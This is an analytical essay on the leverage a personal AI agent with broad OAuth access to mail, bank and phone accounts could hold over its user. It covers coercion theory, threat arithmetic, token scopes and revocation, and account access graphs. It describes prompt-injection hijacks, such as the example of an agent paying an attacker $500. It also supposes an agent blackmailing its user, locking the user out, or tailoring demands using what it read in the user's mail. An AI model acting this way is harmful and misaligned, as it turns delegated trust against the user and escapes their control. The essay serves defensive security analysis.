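# Leverage over the user when one AI agent holds many of a person's accounts

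## What would it mean for an agent to have leverage over its user?

A personal AI agent is a program that uses its user's accounts to do tasks such as reading and answering mail, changing calendar entries, booking travel and paying for things. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI model that receives a task in ordinary language and calls software tools in a loop until it finishes. If the user asks for a summary of every recent mention of some event, the model calls a mail search, opens the messages it finds and writes the summary to a file.

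The agent can work this way only with delegated access, which is a person's permission for software to act in an account on their behalf. Much of the vocabulary comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. To authorize is to grant access, to revoke is to take it back, and a principal is the entity that holds the grant and answers for its use. Some grants lapse when a task ends, while standing access stays valid between tasks until it expires or the user revokes it. Many web services handle such grants through OAuth, a standard that lets users grant access without sharing a password. The grants can be broad. The ordinary case in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) is an agent that can see its user's card numbers, contact details and dietary restrictions, and can send mail, make payments and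 edit the calendar.

An agent with that reach also reads a lot of text written by strangers. A language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page in the same form, and it can mistake one for the other. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by planting text that the agent reads and treats as an instruction. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a five-day trip to Paris, a compromised flight-search service adds a note to its results, and an unprotected agent pays an attacker $500. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that banning an agent from following any instructions in outside text would stop it from using tools, because it has to follow their documentation, which is also outside text. A hijack differs from ordinary work in where the new instruction came from and how far it takes the agent from the original task, but they found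 that the instruction's origin is hard to establish.

The classic precaution is least privilege, the rule that every program should run with what Saltzer and Schroeder called "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, and the same reasoning applies to hijacks. The rule is awkward to apply to agents. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs at installation, but an agent's needs become clear only when the user states a task. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to post a comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track shared work. It needs access to that page and its comment box, and nothing else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions. Granting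 everything once is easier, but several research groups are building systems that limit permissions to what each task needs.

### Coercion and its neighbours

Leverage is the ability to make someone worse off in a way they would pay or obey to avoid. A person can hold leverage for years without using it. Coercion is using a threat to make someone do what they would otherwise refuse.

The modern philosophical debate about coercion starts from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, whose conditions appear in simplified form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*. One party wants to keep another from doing something, and communicates that it will respond with a consequence that makes doing it worse than not doing it. The second party finds this credible and holds back, at least partly to make the consequence less likely. So a threat that fails is only attempted coercion. Most later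 writers agree, though some would count the attempt itself as coercion. The attempt seems the better thing to count when judging an agent, because whether a particular user gives in may depend on their mood that day.

These conditions require a conditional threat. An agent that misreads a request and deletes a year of photographs does real harm by mistake, but it hasn't coerced anyone. An agent that empties a bank account on a hijacker's instructions commits theft rather than coercion. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), distinguished between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you", and added that brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration from the victim. So a hijacker who can already move the user's money has little reason to threaten anyone for it. Threats are more useful for getting things that only the user can supply,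 such as an approval, a signature or silence.

Persuasion falls outside too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry excludes disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling by stipulation, and Kiener's *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also separates coercion from persuasion and manipulation. An agent that flatters or nags its user may be doing something wrong, but it attaches no penalty to a refusal. Kiener notes, however, that some recent scholars count a nudge as coercive if it works by making people ashamed.

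Refusal to help is harder to distinguish from leverage, because a threat to stop helping can be a real threat. An agent that declines to forge a reference leaves its user no worse off than before. Whether a conditional refusal ("do this, or the service stops") is a threat depends on the baseline, since a threat proposes to make its target worse off than that baseline and an offer does not. A robber makes a threat because the victim would normally keep both purse and life, whereas a travel agent who withholds a holiday until the customer pays makes an offer, because the customer would not normally get the holiday free.

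Nozick saw that "normally" can refer to two baselines: what usually happens and what morally ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer by the first baseline but a threat by the second. Nozick let the target's preference decide between them. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is still the usual starting point, relied on the moral baseline and set two tests: refusal must leave the target worse off than they ought to be, often because the consequence would violate their rights, and the target must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Even he accepted that different disputes call for different baselines, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. David Zimmerman proposed asking what the target could have had if the other party had not prevented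 it.

Suppose the company behind an agent tells a long-standing user that the price will double and that service will stop if they do not pay. The user is worse off than last month, but the company probably does not owe them the old price, so on Wertheimer's tests this looks like ordinary commerce. It looks like coercion if the company also holds the only copy of the user's correspondence and will not release it until they pay, because the user has a claim to their own letters. On Zimmerman's view, the price demand would also be coercive if the company had deliberately made it hard to move to a competitor.

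Blackmail is another hard case for the moral baseline, because the threatened act, such as reporting a crime, may wrong nobody in itself. Kiener describes theorists who still consider the threat "enrol in this clinical trial or I will report your crime" illegitimate, because the report has no proper connection with the demand. An agent that has read its user's mail may well know things it could use in such a threat.

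### When a threat works

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) works out when the target of a threat should give in. Suppose complying is worth 0 to the target, defying the threat without being punished is worth 1, and defying it and being punished is worth −*X*. If the chance of punishment is π, defiance is worth (1 − π) − π*X* on average, so the target does better to comply when that figure is below zero, which is the same as π(1 + *X*) > 1. The target should therefore give in when the chance of punishment, times the harm it would do (1 + *X*, the drop from unpunished to punished defiance), exceeds what the target gives up by complying (1).

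Suppose a user faces a demand that would cost $200 to meet. They think that refusing carries a 25% chance of the threatened harm, which they would consider as bad as losing $2,000. They can also leave by withdrawing the agent's access, recovering their accounts and setting up elsewhere, which would cost $400 in time and losses. The figures are invented, and the table assumes the user picks the cheapest option.

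| Situation (complying always costs $200) | Expected harm of refusing | Cost of leaving | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 25% × $2,000 = $500 | $400 | Comply |
| Limits on the agent cap the harm at $600 | 25% × $600 = $150 | $400 | Refuse |
| The threat is less credible | 5% × $2,000 = $100 | $400 | Refuse |
| Leaving is easy | 25% × $2,000 = $500 | $50 | Leave |
| Leaving is easy, but half the harm would survive it | 25% × $2,000 = $500 | $50 + 25% × $1,000 = $300 | Comply |

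Different safeguards affect different columns of the table. A spending limit or a backup reduces the harm, and being able to revoke access quickly makes leaving easier. Revoking access can't recover the information in the last row, which someone has already copied. A frightened person may pay even when the calculation doesn't justify it.

A threat may lack credibility because carrying it out after the target has refused usually leaves the threatener worse off. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists ways around this problem, including a mechanism that retaliates automatically and that nobody can stop. Ordinary software could serve as such a mechanism, but a language model would be less reliable because the same prompt can produce different behaviour on different runs. An outsider who already holds someone's private letters, though, may have so little to lose by publishing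 them that the target has little reason to doubt the threat.

As Schelling stressed, a threat also needs a matching assurance that the pain will stop if the victim obeys. Suppose the user in the starting case believes that the harm would still have a 20% chance of happening after payment. Paying then reduces the risk by only 5 percentage points, which is worth $100, less than the $200 payment. Stolen information has this weakness as a bargaining tool because the victim can rarely check that every copy is gone.

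The agent also has to choose how much to demand. In the starting case, any demand below $400 would succeed, and the user would rather leave than meet a larger one. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser models how a coercer makes this choice in disputes between states. A larger demand brings more if it succeeds but is more likely to be refused, and the coercer has to guess because it cannot see how determined the target is. An agent with access to the user's mail and bank statements could guess much better, because they show what the user can afford and, in Schelling's phrase, "what an adversary treasures and what scares him".

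### Sources and holders of leverage

An agent's access to a user's accounts can give it leverage in three ways. The agent can learn private information whose disclosure would hurt the user. It can act as the user, for instance by sending messages in their name or spending their money. It can also lock the user out by changing the settings or credentials on which their own access depends. These forms of leverage differ mainly in how they end. The power to act normally ends when the user revokes the agent's access, but whoever copied private information still has it. A lockout harms the user directly and also makes it harder for them to stop using the agent.

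Who would be using the leverage matters as much. It could be an outsider who has hijacked the agent. Most security research considers this case; Zhang and colleagues, for example, assume that the user's own agent is benign and that the adversary is in the services it deals with. It could also be the company that runs the agent, which has a name, a reputation and a legal address, and is more likely to apply pressure by changing its terms than by demanding a ransom. Or it could be the agent itself, if its underlying model came to pursue something the user opposed and used a threat to get it. Defences against one of these may not work against another. For example, a filter that catches planted instructions would not stop pressure from the company.

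Access makes coercion possible, but it is no evidence of whether an agent would attempt it. That depends on how the model behaves, which researchers have begun to test with staged blackmail scenarios.

Giving one agent several accounts may create more leverage than spreading them across separate programs. Suppose a user has five accounts, and misuse of each could do $400 of harm. With the 25% chance used above, a hijacker who controls one account can threaten an expected loss of $100, which is too little to extract $200. A hijacker who controls an agent with all five can threaten $500. Both arrangements put $2,000 at stake, and if each program had a 2% chance of falling to an attacker, the expected loss from plain damage would be $40 in both. Coercion is different because a threat works only if the expected loss is greater than the demand, and pooling the accounts can make it greater.

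Saltzer and Schroeder recommended separation of privilege, which means requiring two keys and giving them to different holders, so that no single accident or breach of trust is enough to compromise what they protect. This protection is lost when one agent holds both keys. The agent can also use what it reads in one account to act in another. A user who loses one account normally recovers it through a second, which fails if the agent controls that one too.

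Using a single agent still has some advantages. Five programs give an attacker five ways in, and a user may find it easier to monitor and withdraw one grant of access than five. The calculation also depends on the size of the demand, since control of a single account would have been enough if the demand had been $50.

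## What can a user grant, limit and withdraw through OAuth?

A user who relies on one agent for five accounts usually still has to grant access several times, because each service controls access to its own accounts. Before OAuth, someone who wanted an outside program to work in an account had to give it the password. According to *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the program then had to store the password and could reach far more of the account than it needed, with no time limit. The user could stop it only by changing the password, which also shut out every other program that used it. A break-in at any of these programs exposed the password and all the data it protected.

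Under OAuth, a service or a server it trusts issues each program a separate credential and can limit what the credential allows and how long it lasts. In Hardt's example, a user wants a printing service to fetch her pictures from a photo-sharing site. She logs in at a server that the site trusts and approves the request there. The printing service gets a credential for her photos and never sees her password.

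### From request to access

An OAuth grant involves the user, the program requesting access, the service that holds the data, and an authorization server, which checks the user's identity and issues credentials. One company may run both the service and the authorization server, as Google does for Gmail. The usual sequence for an agent to read a user's Gmail has five steps.

1. The agent opens a page from Google's authorization server in the user's browser. The request includes the agent's identifier, a return address and the scopes it wants. A scope is a named permission, such as reading mail.
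2. The server logs the user in and shows a consent screen with the requested permissions. The user accepts or refuses.
3. If the user accepts, the server sends the browser back to the agent's return address with a short-lived code.
4. The agent sends the code straight to the authorization server, which checks it and replies with an access token, the credential that software presents to use its permissions. The server may add a refresh token, which the agent can use to get more access tokens later.
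5. The agent attaches the access token to each request it makes to Gmail. Gmail checks the token and either carries out the request or rejects it.

The code passes through the browser, where it could leak, so it works only once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes. If someone tries to use it again, the server must refuse and should cancel any tokens it has issued for that code. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), which updates the standard's security advice, requires another check for programs that run on the user's own device. The program generates a secret, normally sends only a scrambled version in step 1, and sends the original in step 4, so a thief who has only the code can't complete the exchange.

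These documents come from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. In them, "must" means a requirement, "should" means a recommendation that allows exceptions, and "may" means an option. Many of the rules that would restrict an agent are only recommendations.

Hardt lets the authorization server either ask the user for approval or establish it "via other means", so a consent screen is optional. The server may also grant fewer scopes than the program requested, as long as it tells the program which ones it granted. A service can therefore let users accept some permissions and refuse others, but it doesn't have to.

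Access tokens often expire quickly, and those in Hardt's examples last an hour. The agent can then use a refresh token to get a new access token without involving the user, so its access is ongoing. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues call refresh tokens an attractive target for attackers because each one represents all the access the user granted to that program.

A refresh token can also carry more permission than the access token issued with it. A draft standard by Parecki (2026) describes a server that issues a refresh token for a range of operations and an initial access token for only one of them. Under the draft, the server would tell the program what its refresh token covers. Until servers do this, someone who inspects only an agent's current access token may underestimate what the agent can do.

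### Gmail's scopes and one flight confirmation

Suppose the user tells the agent to "find my flight confirmation". The agent has to search for one message and read it once. Google publishes the scopes through which outside programs can access Gmail, and the table compares five of them with what this task needs.

| Gmail scope | What it allows | Google's category | Use for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
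| Metadata | See labels and headers, but not message text | Restricted | Might locate the message, but can't open it |
| Read-only | See all messages and settings | Restricted | Enough |
| Send | Send mail as the user | Sensitive | None |
| Modify | Read, write and send mail, but not delete it permanently without going through the trash | Restricted | Enough, with unneeded power to send |
| Full mail | Read, write, send and permanently delete all mail | Restricted | Enough, with unneeded power to send and destroy |

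The read-only scope is the narrowest one in the table that works, but it lets the agent read the whole mailbox. If the agent needs one message in a mailbox of 20,000, it can also read the other 19,999 for as long as its refresh token works. So a developer can follow Google's advice to choose the narrowest scope and still be far from least privilege.

The scopes could also give an agent different kinds of leverage. An agent with read-only access could learn private information but could not send email from the account. The send scope alone would let it write in the user's name without being able to read the mailbox. The modify scope allows both.

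The full-mail scope adds the power to destroy the user's records. Google tells developers to request it only if their program must delete mail immediately and permanently. But the scope also covers any use of IMAP, SMTP and POP3, the long-established protocols that mail programs use to fetch and send messages, according to Google's *The following scopes are categorised as "restricted"*. A developer who connects an agent through one of these protocols may therefore get the power to erase the mailbox without wanting it.

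Google offers tighter permissions for add-ons, which are small programs that run inside Gmail. One of them lets an add-on view messages only when the user interacts with it. That would suit a button beside an open email but would be less useful for an agent that is supposed to sort the mail overnight.

The categories in the table determine how closely Google reviews an app. Non-sensitive scopes require only a basic check, sensitive ones require additional verification, and restricted ones, which give wide access to user data, require a stricter process. An app that stores restricted data on servers or transmits it must also pass a security assessment. This rule presumably covers most agents whose model runs in a data centre, because the user's mail has to be sent to the model.

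Google ranks permission to read mail as more serious than permission to send it. That order seems right for coercion, because revoking access doesn't erase what someone has already read. But a single message sent to the wrong person can be just as hard to undo.

Reviewers check whether an app's scopes match its features. Google's *Restricted scope verification* gives the example of an app that only occasionally sends mail, which should not request full access to the user's email. The test works well for an app with one job, but a general-purpose agent's features include whatever its user might ask for. A reviewer can question why such an agent needs permanent deletion but can hardly object to its reading mail. The review also covers the whole app, and nobody repeats it when the user sets a new task.

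The consent screen is the user's own chance to check what access an agent is requesting. Google describes the read-only scope to developers as "View your email messages and settings." The description is accurate, but a user could approve it while thinking of a single flight confirmation rather than ten years of correspondence. Google also tells developers that users more readily grant access to limited, clearly described scopes. That gives developers a reason to ask for less, but it doesn't show that users understand what they approve.

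### What scopes leave out

In Hardt's standard, a scope is a string of characters whose meaning the authorization server defines in advance. A program can request several scopes, and each one only adds to its access. A user can't approve read-only access "except for messages from my doctor" unless the mail provider has created a scope for that.

Fixed strings are also poorly suited to expressing details. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* describes scopes as sufficient for a request to read someone's profile, but not for a request to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant. A bank could create a scope for that one payment, but it would need another for every other combination of payee and amount. Gmail's send scope also doesn't list permitted recipients or set a maximum number of messages. Tesla's scopes for its cars are similarly broad named permissions.

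The purpose of access is even harder to limit, because Gmail receives the same kind of request whether an agent opens a message to find a flight number or to find something embarrassing. Google's policies allow developers to use the data only in ways they have described to users. Google can enforce those policies against the agent's company, but not against an outsider who has hijacked the agent.

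Security researchers have long called this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority for someone who has none. If a planted instruction leads an agent to send a message, the agent presents a valid token with the right scope, and every OAuth check succeeds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for checking at each tool call whether the right person authorized that specific action, since holding a credential doesn't prove that they did.

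Even when each grant is limited, the possible harm adds up across grants. Suppose that each service in the earlier five-account example caps the possible harm at $400 and every cap works. A hijacker who controls the agent can still threaten the full $2,000, because each cap covers only one service. A bank also can't set a rule such as "no transfers above $100 by an agent that can also read this customer's mail", because OAuth gives the bank no information about the agent's other grants.

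This blindness is partly a side effect of good security. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues recommend that each access token work at only one service, or at a small set of services if that isn't feasible, so that someone who steals a mail token can't use it at the bank. This separation protects the user less against someone who has taken over the agent, which holds all the tokens and can use each at the service it was issued for.

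Large providers can see somewhat more, because one authorization server may issue tokens for several services. Google could in principle notice that the same agent has access to a user's mail, calendar and files, and set a joint limit, but it would still not know about the agent's access to the user's bank account. The company that runs the agent normally knows about every connection, but the user may need protection from that company too.

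Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named two main unsolved problems: limits on combined access, which they call aggregation bounds, and enforcement at the moment an agent tries to act.

### Standards that go further

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell define rich authorization requests, which replace or supplement the scope string with a structured description of what the program is requesting permission to do. Their main example is a bank transfer of 123.50 euros to "Merchant A", including the merchant's account number. The authorization server shows the user these details and enforces them together with the bank. A hijacker who later took over the agent could not use that permission to pay a different account.

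Developers have to word such requests carefully, because the permission covers every combination of the values in a single item. An item that lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" covers all four combinations. A program that needs only to read contacts and write photos must use a separate item for each.

The method suits payments because the payee and the amount are set before the agent requests permission. It is harder to use for searches, because the agent can't identify the email that holds a flight confirmation, and request access to that email alone, until it has searched the mailbox. A mail provider could run the search itself and release only the matching message, but it would then have to judge what counts as a match.

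An authorization server often needs to know whether a program is asking for more or less than the user has already approved. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell explain that there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests, because each service gives the fields its own meaning. This also makes it harder to set a joint limit on a user's grants, because a company trying to add them up would have no common scale for a mail permission and a bank permission.

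The published standard has no common way for a program to find out what kinds of detailed request a service accepts, so developers have to agree on them separately. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) is a draft that would let programs look this up. For now, an agent using an unfamiliar service can't count on being able to make a narrow request, even if the service supports one.

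Another extension deals with work that one program passes to another, as when a travel agent asks a second, specialized agent to check the user's calendar. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes how a program can trade its token for a new one that covers only the next step. In the document's example, the new token lasts one minute.

The new token can also record who is acting. In what Jones and colleagues call impersonation, the receiving service can't distinguish the agent from the user. In delegation, the token identifies both the agent and the user it is acting for. A user who disputes a message sent in their name would want a record of delegation. McGuinness (2026) writes that existing standards don't provide a consistent way to record this, and proposes one in the draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*.

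The 2025 security guidance for OAuth in general, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, forbids the old method in which a program collects the user's password and exchanges it for a token. It also requires authorization servers to tie refresh tokens to the scopes and services that the user approved. It recommends, but does not require, that each access token carry only "the minimum required" privileges and that access tokens be bound to the program that received them, so that a stolen token would be useless to anyone else.

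#### Rules for agents' connectors

Many connectors, the ready-made links between an agent and an outside service, use a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 28 July 2026) sets out the protocol's current access rules.

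Those rules build on OAuth 2.1, a draft revision of the core standard, but authorization is optional in MCP. Connectors that work over the web should follow the rules, while those that run as programs on the same machine as the agent and communicate with it directly should instead take their credentials from the surrounding system. The protections below therefore don't cover every connector.

Where the rules do apply, an agent must name the connector it wants a token for, and the connector must reject tokens meant for any other. A stolen calendar token then can't open the mailbox. Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that binding a token to one connector protects the user this way only when the authorization server supports it.

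Under the rules, agents should also request only the scopes they need. If an agent later tries something its token doesn't cover, the connector returns a list of the missing scopes, and the agent can ask for a new token. The new request should include the old scopes as well as the missing ones, so that the agent keeps permissions it may need for other work.

As a result, access tends to grow. Suppose an agent reads a file on Monday, edits one on Wednesday and deletes one on Friday, and the user approves a new permission each time. By Friday the agent can read, edit and delete, although each task needed only part of that access. The user may never have considered the total. The procedure has steps for adding scopes but none for dropping them when a task ends.

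| Standard | What it adds for the user | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Separate credentials and named scopes for each program | In wide use |
| Rich authorization requests | Limits on details such as payee and amount | Published; each service decides whether to offer it |
| Token exchange | Narrower tokens for onward calls, and a record of who acted | Published; optional |
| 2025 security guidance | Stricter handling of tokens | Published; part requirement, part recommendation |
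| OAuth 2.1 | A revised core that takes in the 2025 guidance | Draft |
| MCP authorization | OAuth rules for agents' connectors | In use; optional |
| Zehavi's, McGuinness's and Parecki's proposals | Descriptions of detailed requests, of agents' identities and of refresh tokens | Drafts |

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) compared MCP with three popular toolkits for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen). They asked what would stop an agent from exceeding its authority if an attacker fully controlled the model's output. By default, the three toolkits provided no protection and left developers to add it. MCP provided partial protection, mostly because each token works at only one connector and software outside the model checks it. MCP did not stop a hijacked agent from misusing a permission it legitimately held. They ran code to test LangGraph but judged MCP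 from its written rules, so their result doesn't show how well actual connectors follow those rules.

They also simulated 2,000 cases in which one agent handed a job to another, in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked second agent could take all 8,100 actions if the first had passed on its broad credential, but an average of 1.5 if the credential had been limited to the job. Both authors work for a company that sells this kind of control, and the 8,100 figure depends on their assumption that one credential gives access to everything. The simulation shows how much difference narrowing credentials could make in the worst case, but not how much excess access real users have granted.

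### Taking access back

Access ends most simply when the tokens expire. But an agent that also has a refresh token can use it to replace an expired access token. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues recommend that refresh tokens expire after a period without use, and let the authorization server decide how long. An agent that checks its user's mail every morning would probably use its refresh token too often for it to expire, even if the user had forgotten about the agent.

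*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how a program can cancel a token before it expires by sending a request to the authorization server that issued it. The standard requires servers to be able to cancel refresh tokens, but only recommends this for access tokens.

The difference depends on how a service checks access tokens. Some services look up each token at the authorization server when an agent presents it, so a revoked token stops working almost at once. Others use self-contained tokens, which they can check without contacting the authorization server, so a revoked token may keep working until it expires. If an agent receives a one-hour token at noon and the user revokes its access at 12:05, the agent could keep its access for another 55 minutes. A service can shorten this gap by issuing tokens that last only a few minutes.

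In this procedure the program sends the revocation request, for example when the user logs out or uninstalls it. A user who deletes an agent and assumes that its access has ended is therefore relying on the agent's software to have sent the request, even if they deleted the agent because they no longer trust it. It is safer to revoke the grant at the service itself, usually on a settings page that lists connected apps. The standard allows for this but doesn't specify how it should work.

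The user usually has to revoke access separately at each provider, because an authorization server can cancel only the tokens it issued. Google can cut off an agent's access to Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but not to the user's bank. If there are ten providers and each takes three minutes, the user would need half an hour and might forget some of them. A "disconnect everything" button in the agent's own app would be quicker, but the user would again be relying on the agent's company.

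With connectors, users may struggle even to find where to revoke access. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the chain of authorization may run through several systems and organizations.

Changing the password may not end a program's access either. It used to be the only way to shut out a program that had the password, and many people would still try it first. Under the 2025 guidance, an authorization server may cancel refresh tokens when the user changes their password, but it doesn't have to.

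Jones and colleagues explain that when an agent exchanges one token for another, the new token isn't closely tied to the old one, and cancelling the old one doesn't cancel the new one unless a particular system has been set up to do so. If the travel agent has already obtained a token for its calendar helper this way, the helper might keep its access after the user has cut off the travel agent. This would hardly matter if tokens expired after a minute, but the standard sets no maximum lifetime.

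These delays weaken the user's bargaining position because they make it harder to leave. Half an hour on settings pages is a small burden compared with the $200 demand in the earlier example. The user may lose more from what happens while they work through the list, particularly if the agent can still act.

Revoking a token also leaves the agent's copies of the user's data in place. Emails the agent read last week may remain in its conversation history, in notes it keeps about the user or in its company's logs. How long they stay there depends on the company's retention terms and on any deletion rights the user has by law. Google's policies restrict what a developer may do with Gmail data, but the user still has to ask the company separately to delete it, and OAuth provides no way to check that the company has done so.

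## How does control of one account give control of others?

A list of the permissions a user has granted can understate what an agent can reach, because some accounts give access to others. Most services let people who have forgotten a password regain access through something else they control, usually a mailbox or a phone number. Rao (2025) describes this process, called account recovery, in *Lost and Found*. The user clicks "forgot password", and the service sends a one-time code or link through a channel the user registered earlier. Whoever returns the code or opens the link can set a new password. The person asking hasn't logged in, so the service has little evidence of who they are beyond their ability to read the message.

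A mailbox matters for more than its messages because its owner may rely on it to recover dozens of other accounts. A phone number has a similar role because many services text login and reset codes to it. Services also use email and text messages to send alerts about new logins, changed settings and payments.

These messages protect the user only if nobody else reads them. Suppose a bank texts a code to confirm each payment, and the user's agent can read the user's texts. The agent can then start a payment and confirm it, supplying both proofs that the bank requires. If it can also delete messages, the user may never see the alert.

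### Account access graphs

Checking accounts one at a time misses these links. *User Account Access Graphs* (Hammann, Radomirović and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to map all of a person's accounts together with whatever opens them. The paper points out that the main login is rarely the only way into an account. Others include recovery methods, password managers and single sign-on (using one account to log in at other services). Physical objects can also provide access. For example, someone with access to a person's letterbox could obtain credentials sent by post.

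In an account access graph, each point, or vertex, is an account, a device or a credential such as a password, PIN or fingerprint. An arrow from one vertex to another means that the first helps to open the second. Each arrow has a colour, and a person needs the starting points of all the same-coloured arrows leading to an account, as with a password and a login code, while different colours show alternative ways in. Formally, the graph is a set of vertices *V*, a set of colours *C* and a set of arrows *E* ⊆ *V* × *V* × *C*.

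Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022), in *I’m Surprised So Much Is Connected*, give a small example with one phone and one mailbox:

- Unlocking the phone takes the phone itself and either a fingerprint or a PIN.
- The phone displays incoming texts in full on its lock screen.
- The mailbox opens with a password, and a code sent by text can recover it.
- The unlocked phone has a mail app that is already logged in. This gives "basic" access to the mailbox, which may not include security settings such as changing the password.

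One can assess the risk of takeover by working backwards from the mailbox to its access sets. An access set is a group of things that together are enough to open the account, where every item is needed. The password is one access set. The phone is another, because it displays the recovery code even when locked, so a thief who has it needs no password, PIN or fingerprint.

Hammann and colleagues call this a backdoor, meaning that a particular attacker can get in with the help of a recovery method but not through the main login alone. The example also has a backdoor for someone who carries out a SIM swap, taking over the phone number by impersonating its owner to the phone company.

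The same graph shows the risk of lockout. Tajali (2024) explains in *Generating Account Access Graphs Using Open-Source Intelligence Data* that a lockout set is a group of things whose loss shuts the user out. It must include at least one item from every access set. In the example, the user loses the mailbox only by losing both the password and the phone, since either one is enough to get back in.

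The table starts from the published example and then changes its recovery route.

| Recovery by text | What opens the mailbox | Can someone who hijacks the phone number get in? | What locks the user out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code visible on the lock screen | Password, or locked phone | Yes | Losing the password and the phone |
| Code hidden until the phone is unlocked | Password, or phone with its PIN or fingerprint | Yes | Losing the password and the phone, or the password and both ways of unlocking |
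| Switched off | Password | No | Losing the password |

Hiding the code stops the phone thief with almost no inconvenience to the user. Switching off recovery by text closes both backdoors, but a user who forgets the password can then lose the mailbox. Radomirović (2025) reports in *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* that attackers have exploited some combinations of links to take over accounts and steal cryptocurrency, while people who lacked other links have accidentally lost important accounts and crypto wallets.

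An agent that can read the phone's texts could recover the mailbox in the first two rows without knowing its password. An agent connected to the mailbox through OAuth would have something closer to basic access. It couldn't change the mailbox's own password, but it could read the reset messages that other services send there.

The graphs can also be used to score each account's security. In a typical scheme that Tajali describes, a route that requires several things is as hard to use as its hardest part, and an account is as secure as its easiest route. If an account scores lower with its recovery arrows than without them, it has a backdoor, because recovery is easier to exploit than the main login.

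The original graphs show a set-up at one moment, but an intruder may change it. Someone who gets into an account can replace its recovery number and so remove the owner's way back in. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs*, by Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, extends the method to track users and adversaries adding and removing credentials. This version is more useful for studying leverage, because a lockout threat depends on what the intruder can cut off as well as what they can open.

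### How people's accounts connect

In February and March 2020, Hammann and colleagues interviewed 20 people for 60 to 90 minutes each. They drew a graph of each person's accounts, ran a program to find backdoors and discussed the result with the participant. The graphs had 30 to 59 vertices, and complete graphs would probably have had more because the interviewers didn't ask about every account.

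A device was the most central vertex in 14 of the 20 graphs, and in eight of those the device was the phone. Centrality measures how much a vertex contributes to opening everything else. Each vertex scores 1 for itself plus a share of every access set it belongs to. For example, one participant's bank PIN appeared in one access set with one other item and in two access sets with two other items each, so it scored 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3, or about 2.17.

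That PIN also shows how a user can protect one account when others are taken over. Nothing else in the graph gave access to the PIN, and every route to the bank account required it, so control of the participant's email and phone would not have been enough to get into the bank account.

Other set-ups had fewer barriers. Seven participants had at least one cycle, a loop in which each account gave access to the next. In three of the cycles, two email accounts served as each other's recovery address, so whoever got into one could get into the other. For one participant, anyone with an open session in one mailbox could recover a second mailbox without a password. An agent with ordinary access to the first mailbox would be in much the same position.

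All but two participants used text messages for login codes or recovery, and almost half let the texts appear on a locked screen. None fully understood how their accounts were connected. One said that "everything is almost accessible if they have your phone". Some had also been locked out of accounts. One who moved abroad and lost a phone number couldn't get into either of two email accounts for 30 days.

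The sample was small and young, with an average age of 25.5. Most participants were interested in information security, and many were probably students, so we can't use the sample to estimate how common each weakness is among the public. But people with less interest in security would probably know even less about how their accounts connect, and they must decide which accounts an agent may safely read.

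### Recovery since 2012

A well-known loss of this kind happened to Mat Honan, a journalist at *Wired*, in August 2012. He wrote in the magazine that hackers who wanted his short Twitter name talked their way past phone support at Amazon and then Apple. His Apple address was the recovery address for his Gmail account, which they used to get into his Twitter account. Within about an hour they had deleted his Google account and remotely erased his phone, tablet and laptop, including family photographs he hadn't backed up. They didn't coerce him, since they made no demands, but a threat to do the same would have been serious.

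Amazon and Apple tightened their phone-support rules soon afterwards. Large providers now rely more on second login steps and on checks triggered by unusual sign-ins. Google (2019) reported that adding a recovery phone number to an account could stop up to 100% of attacks by automated bots, 99% of bulk phishing attacks and 66% of targeted attacks. The protection was weakest against targeted attacks, which are the most relevant to coercion.

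*Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (Büttner and Gruschka, 2024) reports a January 2023 survey of 94 Google users and 91 Apple users. The table compares the survey's Google results with those of an earlier study of Gmail users that the paper cites.

| Setting on Google accounts | 2015 study | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Second login step | 6% | 68% |
| Recovery phone | 62% | 68% |
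| Recovery email address | 17% | 80% |

The two studies recruited participants differently (the 2015 one used leaked lists of email addresses), so the exact size of the changes between them is unreliable. The rise in second login steps is plausible, because Google began turning them on automatically in 2021. The growth in recovery addresses is less reassuring, because it protects people against lockout but also means that more accounts can be taken over through a second mailbox.

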